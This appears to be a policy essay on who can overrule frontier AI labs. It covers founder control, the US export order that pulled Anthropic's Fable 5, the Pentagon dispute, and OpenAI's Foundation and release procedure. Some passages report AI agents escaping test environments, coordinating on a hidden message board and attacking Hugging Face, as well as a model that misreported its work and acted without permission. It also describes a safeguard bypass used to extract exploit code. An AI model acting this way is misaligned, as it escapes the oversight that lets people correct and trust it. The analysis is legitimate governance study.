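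Their departures did affect what xAI did next. In a post quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), Musk said the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026) reports that Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at SpaceX, was in charge of xAI by May. But the people who left had no say in the rebuilding, which brought the lab more firmly under SpaceX. It is unclear how many of them objected to Musk's decisions, how many he pushed out and how many had better offers.

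### Why there are so few open fights

Four of OpenAI's six directors were enough to remove Altman. If eleven of Meta's twelve directors removed Zuckerberg, the removal would probably not last, because he could elect a new board. When formal and de facto control are in the same hands, a sensible opponent takes another job instead of spending months trying to force a leader out. Those who leave often don't explain why, since they may still own shares or want a reference.

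Jeff Dean's departure shows how a difference over priorities can end without a fight. When Hassabis stepped back, Dean and several senior colleagues left Google to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Dean told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which was harder at Google. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing. At a lab with divided control, a chief scientist with those views might have been a valuable ally for one side of the board.

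The absence of public governance crises at Meta and xAI is not evidence of good oversight, because nobody outside those companies can tell whether a director there has ever raised a complaint like those against Altman. Outsiders know about the Altman complaints because OpenAI's directors had enough power to act on them, and because a lawsuit later made the documents public. Judging oversight by counting public crises would therefore make OpenAI look like the worst-governed frontier lab and xAI look fine.

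Better evidence would be a documented case in which Zuckerberg, Musk or Pichai dropped an important plan because a director or a safety team objected. Departures are weaker evidence. Within a week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that such exits were partly due to aggressive recruiting, frustration at falling behind and the hope of getting rich at a lab about to go public, none of which has much to do with oversight.

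Departures can still restrain an owner by making his decisions more expensive. Google has paid large retention bonuses, and some employees told Axios that low morale was partly to blame for the months-long delay of its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. But this pressure works slowly, and an owner can put up with it.

### Is it better to have one person in charge?

Investors increasingly accept unequal votes. Of the 90 companies that went public in the US in 2025, 37 (41 percent) had more than one class of shares, according to *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026). Among technology companies, it was 15 of 31. The average for all companies since 1980 is about 10 percent. Anthropic plans to join them, with a single founders' share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters.

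The best argument for concentrated control is that it makes responsibility clear. If Meta released a dangerous model, everyone would know that Mark Zuckerberg could have stopped it, whereas at OpenAI in 2023 the directors, executives, staff and Microsoft could all blame one another for the outcome. A founder with a majority of the votes can also withhold a product and accept a bad quarter, because investors cannot dismiss him for it. Meta's board makes a milder version of this second argument, saying that the share structure lets management focus on the long term.

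The financial record is at least compatible with this. Ritter finds that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by 18.6 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with the best prospects are also the ones who can insist on keeping control, so the share structure may not have caused the higher returns. Adams and Ferreira review two decades of research and conclude that the structure's effect on a company's value is still uncertain. They also find no evidence that chief executives last longer at companies with unequal votes.

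One proposed explanation is that control is easier to sell when it comes with fewer shares. Suppose a better manager wants to buy control from a founder who knows more about the company. The founder can use that knowledge to hold out for a higher price, and the deal may collapse. With fewer shares to buy, there is less to haggle over. In a $1 trillion company with equal votes, a majority costs at least $500 billion at market prices. If some shares carry ten votes and the rest carry one, it could cost about $91 billion.

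That theory gives little reassurance about the frontier labs. Meta's ten-vote shares normally turn into one-vote shares when their holder sells them, so buying Zuckerberg's stake would not give a buyer his control. The theory also works best for founders who care mainly about money, and Musk is not obviously one of them. Explaining why he wanted more control of Tesla, he said "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted". A founder who thinks he alone can be trusted with a technology may refuse to sell at any price.

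The usual objection to concentrated control is that the founder decides with other people's money. For every dollar that Meta's shareholders lose through a bad decision, Zuckerberg loses about 13 cents. This matters less for AI safety than it may seem, because giving every share an equal vote would do nothing for people who are harmed by a model but own no Meta shares. Ordinary investors might well press for an earlier release than Zuckerberg would choose.

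The more serious problem is that nobody can overrule Zuckerberg. The same control that would let him cancel a dangerous model against the wishes of every investor would also let him release one over the objections of every director and safety researcher at Meta. Those who disagreed could resign, but by then the model might already be in use.

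## Can a government override a lab's owners and managers?

A founder with most of the votes still has to obey the law where his company does business. On June 12, 2026, the US government made Anthropic take its two most advanced models off the market within hours. Anthropic's managers objected publicly, and its directors and shareholders had no vote on the matter. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted the launch of its new model at the government's request.

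*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, describes a de facto licensing system in which developers need permission in practice to release a frontier model, though no statute requires it. The written policy is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2 called for a framework under which federal agencies could vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but it disclaims any licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has kept it secret, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether a lab may still share those models with foreign governments. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that labs would have to keep detailed logs of who had access to the models, and that officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

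Conner, who works for a liberal think tank and might be expected to criticize Trump's policy, made the same argument at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached much the same conclusion in June. The law and policy site Just Security had argued that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without a basis in statute. The government avoided that problem by never announcing such a scheme. It instead used an existing export law against one company and made a request to another.

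| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners | |
| June 12 | Receives the Commerce Department's order and withdraws both models | |
| June 26 | Gets permission to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations | Releases GPT-5.6 to selected partners only |
| July 1 | Restores Fable 5 worldwide, a day after Commerce lifts the controls | |
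| July 9 | | Releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### Why the government acted against Fable

The order required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and compute providers. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted the models withdrawn, but a provider that tests a lab's models can evidently do the lab a lot of harm without a vote or a breach of contract.

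The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

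Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, does not mention a request to fix the flaw. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It later ran the exploit test on eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the reported technique gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere, and banning Fable alone did little for security.

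### Was it legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

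The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country. Commerce also relied on a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The harder question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable send it questions and receive answers without ever seeing its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

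Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The Harvard essay compares the argument with the treatment of ordinary software. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs.

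Rozenshtein finds the government's case more plausible. Export rules also cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might be covered. On that theory, Commerce could ban certain answers, but it could justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members doubted existing law was enough.

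Anthropic complied with the order at once and negotiated. The legal-technology company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic's deal came before any court had settled whether the order was lawful.

### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the settlement. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

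Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) quickly, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in a letter of June 26, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the company's commitment more broadly, as covering "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. It is no clearer what he meant when he later wrote, according to Fortune (2026), that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

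These concessions look modest for a company whose best product was off the market. Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so some of its promises expanded an existing practice. Anthropic also says government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

The government had reasons to settle too. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry, and Axios reported that allies had lost cyber capabilities when the models became unavailable. But waiting was much harder on Anthropic, which could not sell Fable anywhere without the government's consent. Officials could have left the ban in place for months if they were willing to put up with the complaints.

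### OpenAI complied without an order

OpenAI had been planning an open release of GPT-5.6 when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked it to restrict the model to a small set of approved partners. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" when he announced it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the US government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

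It is unclear who picked the early customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear them first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation, and adds that such a process should not become the long-term default.

OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9 after what it called a green light from the government. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes. Without a list of those changes, we can't tell whether officials improved the model's safety or only delayed its release by thirteen days.

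The GPT-5.6 case is stronger evidence of de facto licensing than the ban on Fable. Governments sometimes recall products, but here OpenAI held back its flagship because officials asked it to. Conner thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, which seems likely. But OpenAI also hoped to shape the permanent rules and had its own reasons to be careful with a model that was good at hacking. Two cases in one month, while officials were still writing the framework, do not establish how the system works now.

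Conner mainly worries that a president could abuse a secret review, for example by delaying one company's model while approving a competitor's. He accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too, and he wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic largely agrees, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models days before he received the order.

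### Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon

By June, Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department for months. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) traces the dispute to a $200 million contract from July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on access for all lawful purposes, and the talks failed.

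In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. It made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Trump also banned the government from using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

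The courts disagreed about the government's motive. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted the Pentagon's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

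Together, the rulings confine the damage mostly to military work. The Pentagon may refuse to use Claude and keep contractors from using it on Pentagon projects, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with those contractors' civilian divisions. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

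In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the majority treated Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models as a security risk. On this view, a lab would be a safer military supplier if it gave up the power to intervene, which is awkward for anyone who wants labs to be able to stop misuse after a sale.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before its planned stock-market listing. This is a litigant's estimate, with no public breakdown to support it. The original contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so most of a loss that large must have come from other customers.

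Anthropic has not given up its two conditions, and after losing the appeal it said it remained confident in its position. The Pentagon has not had to give way either, because it found other suppliers. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic, and Google followed with its Gemini deal in April. Each side could do without the other, though with some difficulty for the military. In June, by contrast, Anthropic needed permission to sell Fable and could not get it from any other government.

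The Pentagon dispute also makes the June order harder to interpret. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. In a second article, Just Security noted speculation that Commerce had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Nobody has proved this, and Lin's finding of retaliation concerned the Pentagon's actions, not Commerce's.

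### Requests that a lab can refuse

The White House has also tried persuasion. On September 29, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

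The accord may matter most at Meta and SpaceX, where no shareholder or director can force Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk to accept an auditor. Even there, the founder would probably choose the auditor, and the White House has announced no penalty for missing the deadline. Signing also required little of Anthropic and OpenAI, which announced in the autumn that outside evaluators were working inside their companies. The commitments will be a better test of the government's influence if an auditor objects to something and the company has to decide whether to act on it.

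The labs have been less compliant about cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption and reported them to the government. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026) relays a New York Times report from early December that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, announced no pause. In it, the labs said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

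The agency presumably wanted to keep the discoveries from spreading, and it got part of what it wanted. The labs could refuse the rest because the agency had only made a request. They were probably also in a better position than OpenAI was in June, since they had no launch waiting for approval. But the statement came within days of the report, and the government may still try to compel them.

### Europe can fine, and China can hold the founders

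The European Union has clearer powers but has used them less. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or eleven days of sales, which would be much less serious than losing the European market.

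By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could begin that month. The Commission had not yet announced a fine or a market restriction under these powers. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so would not cover these tests. European officials have to follow a published procedure, so they act more slowly than Commerce did, but a lab can see the rules and prepare a defense.

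China's treatment of Manus, a developer of AI agents, shows how a state can control a company through its founders. Manus's Chinese founders had moved the business to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. In April China's state planning agency prohibited the deal. This was a more direct use of power over a company's owners than the halt to Ant Group's stock-market listing in 2020.

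Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it was not a frontier lab. The case is still relevant because the buyer and the sellers had agreed and the company had already moved abroad. Relocation gave the founders little protection once they were back in China. The US order of June 12 affected foreign employees' access to two models but did not stop anyone from changing jobs or leaving the country.

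### How far does the state's control go?

Rozenshtein's term "kill switch" fairly describes the US government's power over a release. None of the groups that reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023 could have reversed the Commerce Department's. Anthropic's engineers could not escape the department's authority by moving to another US lab, and investors could lobby officials but not replace them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had to stop offering the models on their clouds.

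The government has much less power over a lab's safety work. The best example is the classifier Anthropic built in June. Officials identified a problem and refused to lift the ban until the company dealt with it, but Anthropic's staff designed the solution. No US official is publicly known to have decided what safety research a frontier lab must do. The federal government also hasn't chosen or removed a frontier lab's chief executive, though state attorneys general have some authority over OpenAI because its parent is a charity.

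More government control also doesn't necessarily mean more safety. In the same year, one department wanted stronger restrictions on Claude and another punished Anthropic for insisting on restrictions. If the Pentagon had prevailed in the contract talks, the government would have overridden management to remove two safeguards.

Officials' lack of expertise limits what they can usefully demand. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that the government had not hired the specialists it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the June order was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Khan served a rival administration, but the record partly supports him. Officials learned of the Fable flaw from a report by Amazon's researchers and of the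 encryption weaknesses from the labs. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the government has formal authority but is often poorly informed, so it can block a model without understanding it but can't design a better one.

The government also uses the models it regulates. Before it allowed Fable to return, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos for a group of US organizations that used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's Claude was reportedly part of the military's Maven targeting system when the war with Iran began in late February, days before the Pentagon called the company a supply-chain risk. Officials can replace one lab fairly easily as long as its competitors are willing to sell. If the leading labs all refused the same demand, as OpenAI and Anthropic now have over cryptography, the government would have to give way, compel them or do without the best models.

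Courts protect labs better against a long campaign than against a short ban. Lin's ruling came about five months after the Pentagon's designation and still saved Anthropic a great deal of business. The ban on Fable lasted less than three weeks. Even a ban that short could make a lab racing its competitors accept a condition it might have defeated in court.

A ban on releases also does little about models that a lab keeps for internal use, as some employees in Mills's report would prefer. The June order did restrict use inside Anthropic, since it covered foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control might keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. But American employees could keep using the models, including to develop the next ones. To stop that, a government would need authority over training or computing power, and would need to know what the lab was training.

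## Who can overrule OpenAI's management today?

OpenAI's parent is a charity, which gave two state attorneys general a power over the company that no federal official had. In Delaware, where OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit in 2015, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, including those incorporated in other states.

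### How two attorneys general changed the restructuring

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. In early May, after Jennings and Bonta had pressed it, OpenAI dropped the plan and announced that the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation. Ten days later, the company answered the petitioners in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), complaining of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose.

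A long lawsuit would have damaged OpenAI enough that Jennings and Bonta did not have to win one. SoftBank could cut its investment by $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. The two officials had no such deadline and lost little by waiting.

OpenAI probably had one source of bargaining power, its headquarters in California. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27, opens with several clauses about jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's growth in the state. OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California, and to notify the attorney general before moving either. These terms suggest that the negotiators discussed the possibility of OpenAI leaving.

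By one count the two states won 20 concessions, ranging from control of the board to annual training for directors. OpenAI still got its new corporate form and removed the cap on investors' profits. Not For Private Gain, a campaign led by lawyers from two advocacy groups, had opposed the conversion. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's mission.

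### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 percent of the commercial company, slightly less than Microsoft. Its control doesn't depend on that stake. It holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. (The California memorandum does not describe the second power as "sole", so it leaves open whether other shareholders can also remove a director. If they did, the Foundation would choose the replacement.)

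The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation cannot dismiss Sam Altman directly, but it could replace the company's directors until it had a board willing to dismiss him.

All of this lasts only while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The attorney general has no veto but could go to court during that time. Neither side can cancel the memorandum alone, and disputes over it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI is unusual among public benefit corporations because the attorney general, who owns no shares, can sue if it breaks certain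 promises about its public purpose.

OpenAI's safety commitments are stricter than ordinary public benefit law. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

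### How a release decision travels through the company

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. High models must have adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models must also have them during development.

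The procedure runs as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests, using a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to estimate what a determined attacker could get from it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel from several parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or a review by outside experts.
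3. If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, how well each protection works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests or recommends stronger safeguards or different conditions.
5. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, specifies that this means the chief executive or someone designated to act instead.
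6. The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2025) describes as overseeing major model releases, can require changes or stop the launch.

The Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release if Altman disagrees with it. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Altman can halt a model on his own, but if he wants to release one, only the company's board or the committee can stop him.

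Under the memorandum, the Foundation and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. It is unclear whether the committee must approve each release or can only object. If every release needs its approval, the committee can block a model by not acting. If it can only object, part-time directors have to spot the problem and agree on a response before the launch date. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has published neither this contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's powers. OpenAI also has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

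The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data before "final review" had delayed other models too. So the committee reviews some models before launch and can delay them. But Kolter also said nobody had pushed back. Managers may have accepted that the committee had the final decision, or they may not have minded a short delay. We can't tell without knowing which models it delayed or for how long.

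### What the committee knows

Kolter may attend every meeting of the commercial company's board and its committees. The company must send him everything it regularly sends its directors, and anything else it sends them about safety. These are good rights, but they mostly guarantee that he knows as much as the directors do, which may not be much. In 2022, Helen Toner, then a director, learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Kolter's committee still depends largely on reports by employees of the company it oversees.

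Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff of its own for this oversight, although it has hired people to run its grants. The Foundation could probably fix this, because the memorandum requires the company to provide the employees, models and research that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides.

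The Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026 illustrates how little may reach the committee. Not For Private Gain, drawing mostly on OpenAI's disclosures, reports that agents OpenAI was testing began using an improvised message board on May 12, though the company meant to keep them apart. Staff noticed but did not understand the significance. On June 27 the responders linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

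Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. It is very unlikely to have heard about the attack before management did. No release was pending, so the matter would not normally have reached the committee. The committee oversees model development, but it has explicit power to halt only releases. OpenAI later said that the committee was overseeing the investigation.

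OpenAI had also been slow to update its written procedure. It had promised to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached a Critical capability. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might already meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was only then rewriting the framework. The same month, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news article.

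A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and was written to comply with Californian and European law. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking it, but Not For Private Gain argues that it is weaker than the *Preparedness Framework*. It mostly covers models released to outsiders and lacks the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical capability. OpenAI says it will keep using both. The company went further on September 28, when *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was still working on the rules. In November, Stokel-Walker still described release decisions under the older procedure.

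### How independent are the directors?

Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* quotes the Foundation's list of eight directors, which included Altman. All except Kolter also sat on the commercial company's board. In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards, and in September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise.

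Replacing the company's directors takes six of eleven votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need the support of at least four of those same directors. Any other members of the Safety and Security Committee must also come from that group.

Christiano is about as qualified for the role as anyone. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government on testing frontier models. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports his warning that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to bring the risk of humans losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

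Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The Foundation specifies that he is only a non-voting observer at the company, where he can hear the directors' discussions. He remains a government adviser but has promised to recuse himself in that job from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His appointment therefore gives OpenAI an expert overseer but reduces the help he can give the government with testing models.

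Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before Delaware's late October 2026 deadline for the Foundation to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. California's version calls for "at least one current" Foundation director besides Kolter, which could mean someone already serving in October 2025. Christiano was not serving then, but his appointment serves the purpose of the rule, and Bonta is unlikely to object.

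Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did. But she says it is "really hard to know" how well anyone governs the companies, because they don't have to publish much. She also worries that because so many directors serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain adds that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

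The Foundation itself holds OpenAI shares worth close to $200 billion. If halting a model reduced OpenAI's value by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, ten times the minimum it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. A director could sincerely believe that those billions would do more good than the halt. The company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests in safety decisions. Because the Foundation is a shareholder, that rule should exclude this argument, but a rule about what directors may think about is difficult to enforce.

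Some of OpenAI's directors may also see the Foundation's job differently. Bret Taylor chairs both the company's board and the Foundation's board, which is supposed to overrule the company on safety. But he testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may have been speaking loosely.

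### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company's researchers raised concerns during internal tests. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

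Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a statement, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also describes the decision as the company's. There is no public sign that the Safety and Security Committee ordered the halt, and OpenAI's procedure leaves such decisions to Altman or his designee. Most likely, researchers found the problems and management agreed with them. The committee may still have played a part, since Kolter says it has delayed models just by asking questions.

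The decision shows that bad test results can reach the people in charge and sometimes lead them to cancel a launch a few weeks away, which not every company would have done. It doesn't show that anyone could have forced them to cancel. Nobody is known to have wanted the model released, so we can't tell from the halt who would have won an argument over it.

OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Business customers would soon have complained about a model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization. Altman was publicly calling for an industry slowdown, and other AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI also probably lost little by holding the model back, because it released a later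 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* (2026).

The committee's power may have influenced the decision even if nobody used it. Jain's team knew that the committee could stop a model that passed every formal threshold, and managers who expect a refusal have little reason to ask. A halt made for that reason would look exactly like a voluntary one. The committee's minutes could settle the question, and OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October 2026, was an obvious place to explain what the committee had done.

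A harder test would come if the committee considered a model too dangerous to release, but the model worked well, customers wanted it and a competitor was about to match it. If management released it anyway, the Foundation could sue over the contract or replace the company's directors. Either step would probably require a majority of the Foundation's board. California's attorney general could act without that majority, but only after learning of the dispute, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to report individual releases.

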